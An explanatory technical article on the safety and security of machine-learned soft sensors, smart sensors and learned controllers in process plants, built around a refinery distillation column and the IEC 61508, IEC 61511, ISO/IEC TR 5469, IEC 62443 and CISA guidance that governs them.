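# Trustworthiness and Security of AI-Driven Sensors in Critical Industrial Processes

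## What AI-driven sensors are and where they sit in a plant

An AI-driven sensor is a measuring device or software function whose output depends on a machine-learned model. The model uses ordinary signals such as temperatures, pressures, vibration or camera images to estimate, for example, how pure a product is or to judge whether a valve has begun to fail. The idea is older than the current interest in AI. *Input Selection Methods for Soft Sensor Design* (Curreri, Fiumara and Xibilia, 2020) traces it to chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical data, and lists uses in refineries, cement kilns, power plants, paper mills and wastewater treatment.

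AI-driven sensors belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, so their errors have physical effects. The severity of those effects depends heavily on where the sensor sits in the plant, which determines what acts on its output and how much time people have to notice a mistake.

### The control loop and the layers around it

A distillation column will serve as the running example. It is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom through a heat exchanger called the reboiler, and vapour rises. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, part of which runs back down the column. Light components leave at the top and heavy ones at the bottom. Suppose the plant sells the bottom product, and the buyer tolerates only a trace of the light component in it. More steam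 drives out more of the light component, so the operator controls purity through the steam valve.

A control loop automates this. A sensor sends a reading to the controller, an industrial computer that adjusts valves, pumps or heaters to hold a measurement at a target value (the setpoint). The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get the error, calculates a correction and moves the steam valve. The sensor then measures the column's response, and the cycle repeats. Most such controllers are PID controllers, which calculate the correction from the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the rate at which the error is changing.

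No instrument measures purity both cheaply and quickly. The research column in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) has a benchtop magnetic resonance spectrometer to measure concentration, with gas chromatography on samples as a second method. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues report in *Input Structure Selection for Soft-Sensor Design* that the laboratory measures the main impurity at a working column in the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava only once every four days, which is too infrequent for a controller. The running example therefore uses a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity nobody measures continuously (here purity) from quantities that instruments do measure (here the column's temperatures, pressures and flows). The controller uses the estimate as if it were an instrument reading.

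Engineers commonly sort plant equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the physical process up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists typical AI uses at each level. Level 0 holds the field devices, which on the column are the thermometers, pressure transmitters and steam valve. Level 1 holds the local controllers, some of which now run small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies. Level 2 holds the supervisory system and the operator's screen. Level 3 holds site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, and CISA places large language models mostly there. The column's soft sensor runs at Level 2, takes its inputs from Level 0 and sends its estimate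 down to Level 1, so a fault or an intruder at Level 2 can reach the steam valve.

The Purdue levels describe how data moves, but not the protections that keep a disturbance from becoming an accident. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a vendor's primer, gives their usual order. The control system holds the process in its normal range. If the process leaves that range, an alarm alerts the operator. If the operator cannot fix the problem, a safety instrumented system takes over. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers grade its required reliability by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The last protections are a relief valve, a dike to contain spills, and the emergency services.

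The column's safety instrumented system is a pressure trip that shuts off the heat, and it contains no learned model. TTE Training's *Shutdown Systems and Alarms* describes the usual circuit. While conditions are normal, every contact stays closed and current holds a solenoid valve open, which lets compressed air reach the trip valve. On the column, the trip valve is the steam valve, and the air holds it open against a spring. When the pressure passes its limit, a contact opens, the current stops, the air escapes and the spring shuts off the steam. A power cut or a burst air line has the same effect.

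Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, asks in *Control systems* that protection be sufficiently independent of control. The soft sensor that Slovnaft runs on its own column uses the pressure at the bottom as an input. If a trip used the same pressure transmitter, one blocked pressure line could give the controller a false reading and disable the trip at the same time. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent devices at once. The column in the example therefore has two pressure transmitters, one for the soft sensor and one for the trip.

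### Four kinds of device

A smart sensor is a physical instrument with its own processor, which may run a learned model inside the device. Schneider and Lehmann, in *Validation Of Smart Sensors For AI-Based Condition Monitoring In Industry*, describe work on one meant to detect valve damage early from vibration in the ultrapure water supply of a semiconductor plant. They recorded six terabytes of data in four weeks with high-precision equipment. They then reproduced the vibrations on a shaker in the laboratory and recorded them again with hardware cheap enough to install throughout a plant. Comparing the two sets of recordings tested whether the cheaper hardware kept the patterns a model would need, but they give no figure for how many damaged valves a finished device would catch.

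A soft sensor has no hardware of its own, and a fault in any instrument that supplies its inputs becomes a fault in its estimate.

A controller can't use the signal from a camera or microphone until a model interprets it. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that detect wind turbine damage from acoustic measurements and surface cracks from ultrasound. Dirt on a lens or a new pump nearby can change such a signal even when the process hasn't changed.

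A learned controller differs from all of these because its output is an action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the main approach, reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions, often in simulation, to find a rule that minimises a quantity such as energy use or distance from the setpoint over time. Some of these controllers tune a PID controller or contain one. Others sit above the conventional controllers and choose their setpoints. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee a stable loop, and that its usual way of handling limits keeps the process within them only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. HSE guidance calls any learning system in direct control "novel", but the guidance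 is old and some plants now run such systems.

The table sets out what a wrong output from each device does in each position.

| Device | Informs an operator | Feeds a control loop | Triggers a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart sensor that detects valve damage | A crew inspects a sound valve, or leaves a damaged one in service | The controller diverts flow from a sound valve, or keeps loading a failing one | A healthy unit stops, or a failing one runs on |
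| Soft sensor for purity | The operator changes the steam for no reason, or ships impure product | The steam settles at the wrong rate while the screen shows the target | The column stops with good product in it, or stays hot when it should stop |
| Camera or microphone with a model that detects leaks | A crew searches for a leak that is not there, or nobody looks for a real one | The controller cuts the feed needlessly, or keeps feeding a leak | The plant stops because of a dirty lens, or does not stop for a leak |
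| Learned controller | The operator receives a bad setpoint as advice and can refuse it | The bad move goes straight to the valve | The device that caused the upset also decides whether to end it |

Sensor errors are least dangerous in the advisory position, where an operator can check a doubtful figure against other readings. Even so, CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and lead to further human error, and HSE assumes that an operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system.

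The check disappears when the soft sensor is inside a control loop. If the sensor reads half a percentage point too high, the controller's accumulated-error term keeps acting until the estimate equals the target, which leaves the true purity half a point too low. The screen shows the column on target, and the error lasts until somebody compares the estimate with a laboratory sample. An estimate that reads too low is more dangerous, because the controller adds steam, the column makes more vapour than the condenser can handle, the pressure climbs and the trip has to act. A soft sensor that switches between several models can also jump at the switch and destabilise the controller that depends on it, as Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors*.

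For shutdowns, HSE recommends measuring as directly as possible. Its example of an indirect measurement is a level gauge that relies on back pressure and gives wrong readings when temperature changes the liquid's density. A soft sensor is far less direct, and its faults are harder to detect. Conventional protective logic can recognise a broken wire or a stuck transmitter because the signal leaves its normal range or stops changing. It can then raise an alarm, trip the plant or exclude the faulty sensor from a vote. A model working from bad inputs usually produces plausible values that keep changing, so these checks can miss the fault.

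### How engineers build a soft sensor

The Slovnaft column, a depropanizer that separates light hydrocarbons, is a well-documented case. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) describes more than two years of historical data from the column, with 32,061 records from the online instruments and 181 laboratory values of the impurity in the bottom product. The laboratory values, about one for every 177 records, are the only evidence of what the model should output.

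The team first cleaned the data by removing 1,207 records from a shutdown, which the operators confirmed. A statistical filter then marked another 6,917 records as outliers, more than a fifth of those left. This cleaning improves the fit for normal running, but it also removes some of the unusual conditions in which a plant most needs a good estimate.

Next the engineers choose inputs. The column offered eleven candidates, among them flows, temperatures, pressures and the heat supplied to the reboiler, and the refinery's own sensor uses three:

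$$\hat{x}_B = a_0 + a_1\,p_B + a_2\,T_{C,B} + a_3\,\frac{Q_B}{F}$$

Here $\hat{x}_B$ is the estimated impurity, $p_B$ and $T_{C,B}$ are the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, $Q_B$ is the reboiler heat and $F$ is the feed flow. Adding more inputs does not reliably improve the estimate. In the team's comparison on 165 samples from the same column, a set of three inputs gave a test error of 0.111 with each of five training methods, including a neural network. With nine inputs, ordinary regression had an error of 0.113 on the data it was trained on and 0.245 on later data, because the model had overfitted, meaning it had fitted noise in the training data.

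Each laboratory value must then be matched with the instrument readings from when the sample was drawn. Curreri and colleagues explain that this is complicated because instruments record at different rates, laboratory results arrive late, and some inputs affect the product only after a delay. If a sample is logged an hour late, its purity value is matched with the wrong temperatures, and no later step will detect the error.

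Training finds the coefficients $a_0$ to $a_3$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the estimates and the laboratory values over the training samples. Training a neural network follows the same principle, with many more coefficients.

Validation tests the model on samples it has not seen, and the result depends on how engineers choose those samples. When Mojto and colleagues (2021) trained on the earlier half of the data and tested on the later half, as in real use, the eleven-input regression had an error of 0.120. When they split the samples at random, the error fell to 0.105 because the training set now included conditions from every period. A random split therefore underestimates the error of a model that will be used on future data. In the chronological test, most of the newer models beat the refinery's three-input formula overall, by 15 to 18 percent in the better cases.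 But when operating conditions changed near the end of the record, their predictions drifted from the laboratory values, while the old formula's stayed close.

Once online, the model produces an estimate from every new set of readings. When a laboratory value differs clearly from the estimate, the software shifts the constant $a_0$ to close the gap, a step called bias correction. In a simulation on the chronological test data, 20 to 30 percent of the depropanizer's laboratory values triggered a correction, depending on the model. At a second Slovnaft unit, which refines gasoil, the range was 75 to 85 percent. The refinery's sensor there had begun to deviate after changes in feedstock and operating conditions, and the plant's managers were unsure of the cause.

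This gradual loss of accuracy is called drift. It happens because the instrument, or the process the model learned from, has changed. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) lists changing raw materials, ageing catalysts, fouling and the seasons among the causes. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) sort the resulting errors into five types: a fixed offset, a proportional error, a hidden change in load such as different feed, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between the model's internal state and the quantity it estimates. Bias correction is designed for a fixed offset, and the other types may need a retrained model.

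*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes retraining either daily or weekly, where drift is slow, or on a trigger, such as prediction errors that stay above a threshold for several periods in a row. Zong and colleagues estimate that collecting new samples, analysing them and retraining takes hours or days, during which the biased estimates continue to affect control, alarms and production schedules. That looks optimistic for a column with one laboratory value every four days, where ten new samples take more than a month. In the meantime, the plant needs a planned way to switch from the AI function to conventional automation, manual control or shutdown. On the column, the controller could ignore the estimate and hold a temperature near the bottom at a fixed value.

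### The basic terms, and how they conflict

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Reliability means that a device performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. A trip that shut off the steam at every doubtful pressure reading would be very safe, but the column would be close to useless because the plant would constantly have to restart it. Designers reduce this conflict between safety and reliability by installing three transmitters and tripping when two of them agree.

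Resilience is the ability to keep a plant in an acceptable state through a fault or an attack, and to recover afterwards. Soft sensors can add to it by providing an estimate when an instrument has failed or is out for maintenance. Replacing the trip's own pressure transmitter with such an estimate would be a mistake. The column would keep running, but the trip would no longer provide independent protection, because it would rely on the same instruments as the control system.

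Security means protecting information and the systems that handle it, so that outsiders cannot read it, nobody can alter it without permission, and it is available when needed. Security often conflicts with resilience. If a soft sensor's supplier can log in remotely to repair the model, the plant recovers sooner, but an attacker who steals the supplier's password can also get in. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out but gives outsiders no standing access, which closes that route but slows repairs.

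Trustworthiness, the broadest of these terms, is how far the evidence justifies relying on a device for a stated use, taking into account its reliability, resilience, security and effect on safety. It differs from the trust people actually place in the device. Mojto and colleagues (2021) observe that operators trust a soft sensor more when it needs fewer corrections, yet a model that engineers correct often may be more accurate. Trustworthiness can also conflict with reliability. Retraining keeps a drifting soft sensor accurate, but as Zong and colleagues point out, changing the parameters of a validated model invalidates its certification and may break behaviour that used to be sound. The plant then has to choose between an old model with good evidence but a growing error and a new one that is probably better but untested in service.

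## Safety and reliability requirements

The strength of evidence required for a device depends on the consequences of its failure, and two international standards express this requirement as a number. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers of transmitters and safety controllers mostly follow it. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries, chemical plants and other process industries, and is mostly used by the companies that design and run plants.

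### From a hazard to a reliability target

The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers usually go through the plant line by line and apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "no" to each flow, temperature and pressure. On the distillation column, "more pressure" could have several causes: the condenser loses its cooling water, the steam valve sticks open, or the soft sensor reads too low and the controller keeps adding steam. The engineers estimate how often each cause would occur and how bad the result would be.

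They then ask how often the company can tolerate that result. If it would happen more often than that, they have to reduce the risk. The best way is to remove the hazard from the design, for instance by using steam too cool to push the column past its pressure limit. Where that is impractical, they add a protective function and calculate how reliable it must be.

Suppose that overpressure threatens the column once in 10 years and that the company tolerates it once in 2,000 years. The pressure trip has to make up the difference:

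$$\text{PFD} \le \frac{\text{tolerable frequency}}{\text{frequency of demands}} = \frac{1/2000}{1/10} = 0.005$$

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the trip fails when the column needs it. The trip may fail at most once in 200 demands. (For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the relief valve, though a real analysis would take some credit for it.) The band that the PFD falls into determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

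| SIL | PFD | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The column's trip needs SIL 2, but SIL 2 alone is not enough, because a trip with a PFD of 0.009 would qualify and still miss the target.

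These bands apply to low-demand functions, which the plant calls on no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, does not allow a PFD below 0.00001 to be claimed for any single system, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. The draft does not prescribe how to determine the SIL, so two companies with different views of tolerable risk can reach different SILs for the same column.

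The soft sensor is not part of the trip, but it affects this calculation because it can change the frequency of demands on the trip. IEC 61511 does not allow a plant to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, so the example's rate of once in 10 years is already close to the lowest the plant may assume. If a drifting soft sensor raised the demand rate to once every 5 years, the trip would need a PFD of 0.0025. If drift raised the rate above once every 2 years, the trip would need SIL 3. IEC 61511 would then require the trip to still work after one dangerous hardware failure, so the plant would have to buy a second transmitter and a second shut-off valve.

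### Hardware faults and systematic faults

The standards make separate demands on two kinds of fault. Random hardware faults come from wear and chance: a transmitter's electronics fail, or a valve sticks. Engineers can count such failures across many similar devices and calculate with the rate. The dangerous ones are those that nobody notices until the trip has to act. If they occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ and technicians test the trip at intervals of $T$, a hidden fault has on average been present for half an interval when the test reveals it, which gives approximately

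$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With yearly testing, the column's transmitter, logic and steam valve can together have at most one hidden dangerous failure per 100 years. Testing every six months would double the allowed rate.

A systematic fault has a definite cause in the design, manufacture or operating procedures, and it remains until someone corrects that cause. If a vessel withstands 15 bar and an engineer sets its pressure trip at 18 bar, the trip will act too late on every demand. Using three voting transmitters will not help, because all three readings are compared with the same wrong limit. All software errors are systematic, since software does not wear out.

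The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, so the standard regulates how people work. For software, it requires a written specification of the safety requirements, a design traceable to that specification, tests of each module and of the whole, and control over later changes, with stricter methods at higher SILs. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the function reaches its target. The trip's SIL 2 therefore rests on a calculation for the hardware and, for the software, on a convention that IEC bases on industry's experience and judgement.

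### Why a learned model fits these standards badly

The convention assumes that someone knew what the software should do before writing it. This is true of the trip, whose whole specification is to close the steam valve within a set number of seconds when the pressure passes the limit, but not of most learned models. The main attempt to deal with this mismatch is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

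TR 5469 explains that, for a learned model, the choice of training data takes the place of the specification. Engineers at the column can require the soft sensor to stay within a tenth of a percentage point of the laboratory value, but they cannot write down the right output for every combination of temperature, pressure and flow, which is largely why they train a model. An assessor cannot trace a particular coefficient of a neural network to the requirement it fulfils.

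The model learns its behaviour from data, so it cannot learn what the data lack, and it learns what they contain only imperfectly. At Slovnaft, for example, the engineers had removed a shutdown and thousands of outliers before training. The model is also harder to repair than ordinary safety software, in which each hazard has its own countermeasure that engineers can test separately. Adding training samples to improve the soft sensor's estimates during start-up may also change its estimates at full load, so engineers have to test everything again.

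A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic. They recur whenever the conditions recur, and three copies of the model make the same mistake together. Yet engineers usually cannot trace an error to a cause and remove it, as they would with a trip limit of 18 bar, and have only a statistical estimate. TR 5469 states that testing yields no hard upper bound on the error rate, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs, and that this interval holds only if the plant's conditions resemble the test data. IEC 61508 provides statistics for hardware that wears out and working methods for design errors. The best evidence about a learned model's design errors is statistical, and the standard offers no established way to convert that evidence into a SIL.

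Diversity is a partial remedy. TR 5469 suggests using models from different teams, with different training data, labels, sensors or hardware. This would do little for the column's soft sensor, because two teams would still use the same few instruments and the same 181 laboratory values.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

The technical report assesses any use of AI by how close it comes to a safety function, expressed as a usage level, and by how far engineers can show that it has the necessary properties.

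| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can decide automatically | A camera model on which the plant relies to shut off the feed at a leak |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A vibration model that diagnoses the trip valve |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a safety system that decides automatically | A model that helps engineers write the trip's logic |
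| B2 | Helps only to develop a safety system that does not decide automatically | A model that helps write the logic of a safety alarm for the operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A soft sensor whose errors cause more demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model that forecasts energy use from a copy of the plant's data |

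The second scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under the existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No known methods would do this for Class III, so TR 5469 provides no way to use Class III technology at any level except D, where the technology cannot affect the safety function.

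The report leaves it to engineers to assign a level to each device. The column's soft sensor belongs at Level C while it feeds the control loop, because its errors move the steam valve. To bring it down to Level D, the engineers would have to limit the valve so tightly that no wrong estimate could raise the pressure enough to trip the column.

A soft sensor's class depends on its model. Slovnaft's three-input formula could qualify as Class I, because TR 5469 allows this for learned parameters that engineers have later analysed and verified. They can check, for example, that more reboiler heat lowers the estimated impurity, as the physics requires. A neural network with the same inputs would more likely be Class II. At every level except D, the scheme covers only models that finish learning before they go into service. This restriction matters for drift because it excludes soft sensors that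 retrain themselves while running. The automatic bias correction common in refineries is arguably a borderline case.

A smart sensor that warns a maintenance crew about valve damage is at Level C if the valve affects safety at all. It moves to A2 when engineers build it into the safety system as a diagnostic, and the evidence it then needs depends on how much the system relies on the diagnosis. If the column's engineers cited such a sensor to justify testing the trip every two years instead of every year, and the model missed every hidden fault, the PFD would double to 0.01, just outside SIL 2. Because a vibration model has no complete specification, it can reach Class II at best.

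Cameras and microphones that detect leaks span the widest range of levels, from Level C for one that alerts an operator to A1 for one that the plant relies on to stop the feed. Under TR 5469, deep learning models are expected to fall into Class II or III. A fixed camera that watches a single pump could be Class II, since engineers can list the lighting and weather conditions it will face and test for them. A model meant to recognise any leak anywhere on the site may well be Class III.

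A learned controller is at Level C if a separate trip protects the plant, because the controller changes how often the trip has to act. If the controller also decides when to shut the plant down, it is at Level A1. It might be Class II if its training has finished and conventional software limits its outputs. A controller that keeps learning on the live plant is allowed only at Level D, whose conditions a device that moves the valves can hardly meet.

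For Class II, the report sets out a procedure in which engineers divide the work into three stages (acquiring data, training, and producing outputs), define the properties each stage needs, choose methods to achieve them, and derive acceptance criteria. For the soft sensor, the first stage might require that every laboratory value carry its true sampling time, the second that the error on later data stay below a set maximum, and the third that the controller reject estimates outside a plausible range. Engineers then include the criteria in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

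TR 5469 emphasizes the equipment around the model more than improvements to the model itself. One design switches to a conventional backup, such as the column's fixed bottom temperature, when a monitor detects a problem. Another restricts the model's output to a safe range. According to the report, if the limits are too tight, the model does little more than reproduce the limiter's behavior. A fixed limit may also fail to protect a plant with inertia, because the column keeps boiling for a while after the steam valve closes. The limit must then depend on the column's state, so that the backup can still bring the column to safety whenever it takes over.

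### The standards under revision

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a device could be certified against. ISO and IEC are replacing it with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 sets requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 works through examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's proposal page for Part 2. The series covers the same three areas as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI as a development tool. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project record for Part 1, specifies that engineers must use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards, so it will not be an easier alternative to them.

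The ISO/IEC series on functional safety and AI systems was not yet finished in December 2026. Part 1 has been on the work programme since May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the latest step for that part was the end of the committee draft's comment period on April 11, 2026. A specification at that stage still needs a final ballot.

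The revision of IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, is further along. Voting on the final draft of the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

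The new edition of IEC 61508 itself does little to address AI. The 2025 draft adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". It applies IEC 61508 to Class I, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It mentions Class III only in a note that SILs can still apply to the hardware on which it runs. If IEC publishes the new edition on schedule and TS 22440 is still unfinished, developers of Class II systems will temporarily lack the final version of a document to which the standard refers them.

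Some of IEC's changes for ordinary software may matter more in daily practice. IEC's catalogue entry for the software part lists new requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and on developers' offline tools. Retraining a model is a change, and a training framework is an offline tool. For hardware, IEC adds requirements on common-cause failures.

All this will reach process plants late. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the complete set of IEC 61511 on sale since February, still has the main requirements from 2016 with an amendment from 2017. IEC 61511 also covers only application programs in restricted languages, such as function blocks that engineers connect on a screen. To use a neural network in a plant's safety logic, engineers would have to turn to IEC 61508, and from there to TS 22440.

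### Whether AI belongs in a safety function

Current standards lean towards keeping AI out of safety functions. The software part of IEC 61508 from 2010 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and TR 5469 notes that some other standards forbid AI outright. One reason is that a safety function acts in conditions that are rare by design, where training data are thinnest. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran et al., 2026) makes the same point about cars, noting that datasets contain too few failures and unsafe situations, which makes models less reliable in the critical cases. Proving a PFD of 0.005 by testing alone would take about 600 faultless demands at 95 percent confidence, all representative of real emergencies. The column does not need a learned model in its trip, because a pressure transmitter measures the hazard directly and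 the model would add ways to fail without protecting against anything new.

The argument for admitting AI is that it may detect hazards that no conventional instrument measures well. A camera, for example, may see a leak before any gas detector does. If the standards exclude AI, detection often depends on an operator noticing the hazard, and HSE puts the operator's failure rate at one in ten at best. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, recommends against disqualifying functions just because they can't be fully specified. It proposes different safety requirements for them, and would allow machine learning only in individual components, not as a single model that runs from sensor to action.

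The car industry has made more progress on this. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a learned model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The model resembles a soft sensor because charge, like purity, has to be inferred from other measurements. The study applies ISO 26262 to the conventional parts and a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, to the model, which is given its own safety requirements. This shows how to divide a system between an old standard and a new one, but it does not give a process plant a failure probability for its own model.

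A common condition for allowing AI in a safety function is a separate safety monitor, which *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes as one of the popular measures in functional safety. But if a conventional monitor can recognise every dangerous output in time, the monitor performs the safety function and the AI is outside it, as opponents of allowing AI want. Supporters and opponents therefore disagree only about hazards for which no such monitor exists, where the model's errors are also hardest to catch.

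Many plants can avoid the dispute by installing the model without claiming any risk reduction for it. TR 5469 assigns Level C to AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. For example, the column could have a camera that cuts the feed when it detects a leak, while the engineers calculate the risk as if the camera were not there. False alarms would still interrupt production, and every restart carries risks. If the camera acts through the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 allows the plant to claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it. A larger claim requires a SIL for the camera, and the requirements for Class II models are still in draft.

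## Security requirements and the law on AI in critical infrastructure

Functional safety calculations use the rates at which equipment fails by accident. An attacker can choose the worst moment and disable a controller and a trip together, so engineers cannot calculate the chance of a successful attack from these rates. Security standards instead grade protection by the kind of attacker it must withstand. The main series for industrial plants is IEC 62443, which IEC develops with the International Society of Automation (ISA). A plant may follow it by choice, or because a customer, insurer or regulator demands it.

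### Zones, conduits and security levels

Under IEC 62443, engineers first divide the plant into zones, which are groups of devices that need the same protection. Conduits are the communication paths between zones. On the distillation column, the pressure trip would have its own zone, the controller and its instruments would form a second, and the supervisory system that runs the soft sensor would form a third. The purity estimate travels to the controller through a conduit, where a firewall could let only that value through, blocking commands that would reprogram the controller. An intruder in the supervisory system could then still falsify the estimate, but could not rewrite the controller's logic or reach the trip.

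The engineers next work out what an attack on each zone could cause and choose a target security level for it.

| Security level | Attacker that the zone must withstand | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casually | An operator changes a setting on the wrong screen |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple tools, few resources and general skills | A former employee tries an old password |
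| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated tools, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control | A criminal group that knows this make of controller |
| 4 | An attacker with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation | A state that wants to damage the refinery |

A zone can have different security levels for different kinds of protection. IEC (2025), a supplement on networked industrial devices, lists seven kinds: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricting data flow, responding to events, and availability. The soft sensor might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, because a falsified purity estimate can overheat the column, while a leaked one is only of interest to competitors. The supplier declares the level a device is capable of, but the plant has to check the level it actually achieves,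 because a transmitter capable of level 3 will not reach it if the technicians keep the factory password.

Unlike a SIL, a security level has no failure probability. An assessor can confirm that the column has the protections for level 3, but cannot calculate how often a level 3 attacker would get past them.

One part of the series, IEC 62443-4-2, sets requirements for individual components. A smart sensor that detects valve damage must identify its users, protect its measurements against alteration on the network, check its own software at start-up, record security events and keep its essential functions running when someone floods it with traffic. It must also check the format and content of any input that affects control, and be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when it can no longer work normally. From level 2 upwards, it must also verify that updates come from the manufacturer.

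These requirements stop many attacks, but a plausible false reading can meet all of them. If someone tampers with a thermometer on the column so that it reads two degrees low, the value still has the right format, falls within the normal range and arrives over an authenticated connection. The soft sensor then calculates the wrong purity.

### What the standard leaves out about models

IEC 62443 has no separate requirements for learned models, so a plant has to treat the soft sensor's model like any other software. It can verify that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but this check does not cover the data used to train the model. An attacker with access to the historian could change a few dozen of the laboratory values before the next retraining, and the new model would be biased but still have a valid signature. A plant could interpret the standard's general rules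 on data integrity as covering the training set, but the series does not specify how to test whether the data are sound or how the model responds to inputs designed to mislead it.

Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, lists other assumptions that learned models undermine. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation, though the views are personal. Conventional security relies on reproducing an incident and patching the faulty component. With a learned model, the incident may not be reproducible, and the repair may require new data and retraining. The point about reproducibility applies more to autonomous software agents than to sensors, because engineers can reproduce a soft sensor's error exactly if they have kept the inputs and the version of the model, including any bias correction then in force. The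 point about patching applies fully to sensors, because retraining can change estimates unrelated to the attack.

Belliardi considers security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent than the corresponding safety standards, and further behind. IEC is revising several parts of 62443, including those on system requirements, secure development and components, but none of the revisions Belliardi lists is specifically about AI. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a European amendment to the part on components, finished its enquiry stage in June 2026 and is planned for publication in August 2027.

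### Guidance from CISA and NIST

Government agencies have tried to fill the gap with guidance. CISA published its principles for AI in OT on December 3, 2025, together with Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The document focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents. It classes regression as traditional statistics, to which operators may choose to apply the same advice. The guidance is therefore aimed less at Slovnaft's three-input formula than at a neural network with the same inputs, although both can drift.

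The first of the four principles is to understand AI, including its risks and the skills that staff need to question its output. The second is to consider whether AI suits the task. At the column, engineers would have to ask whether holding a bottom temperature constant would work well enough. The third is to establish governance and assurance. The company decides who is responsible for the model and tests it away from the plant before trying it in production. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control.

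CISA's table of risks has ten entries. Some concern the model: poor training data, drift, unreliable output, and decisions that nobody can explain. Others concern the plant, such as added complexity, incompatibility with old equipment, new routes for attackers, and false alarms. CISA also warns that operators may lose the skill to run a process by hand, which would leave them less able to take over when the model fails. The table includes regulatory compliance because an auditor may demand a record of decisions that the model cannot readily provide.

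The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce plausible but false statements. Language models have improved a good deal since then, but better average performance still does not give engineers the failure probability they need for a safety function.

For a plant that buys its sensors, the most useful part of CISA's guidance is its advice on suppliers. CISA recommends contracts that require the supplier to disclose a product's AI features, where the model came from and where it runs. The supplier should warn customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and the operator should be able to switch AI features off. The contract should also state whether the supplier may train on the plant's data, because a model can retain information about the process long after the original readings would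 have lost their value.

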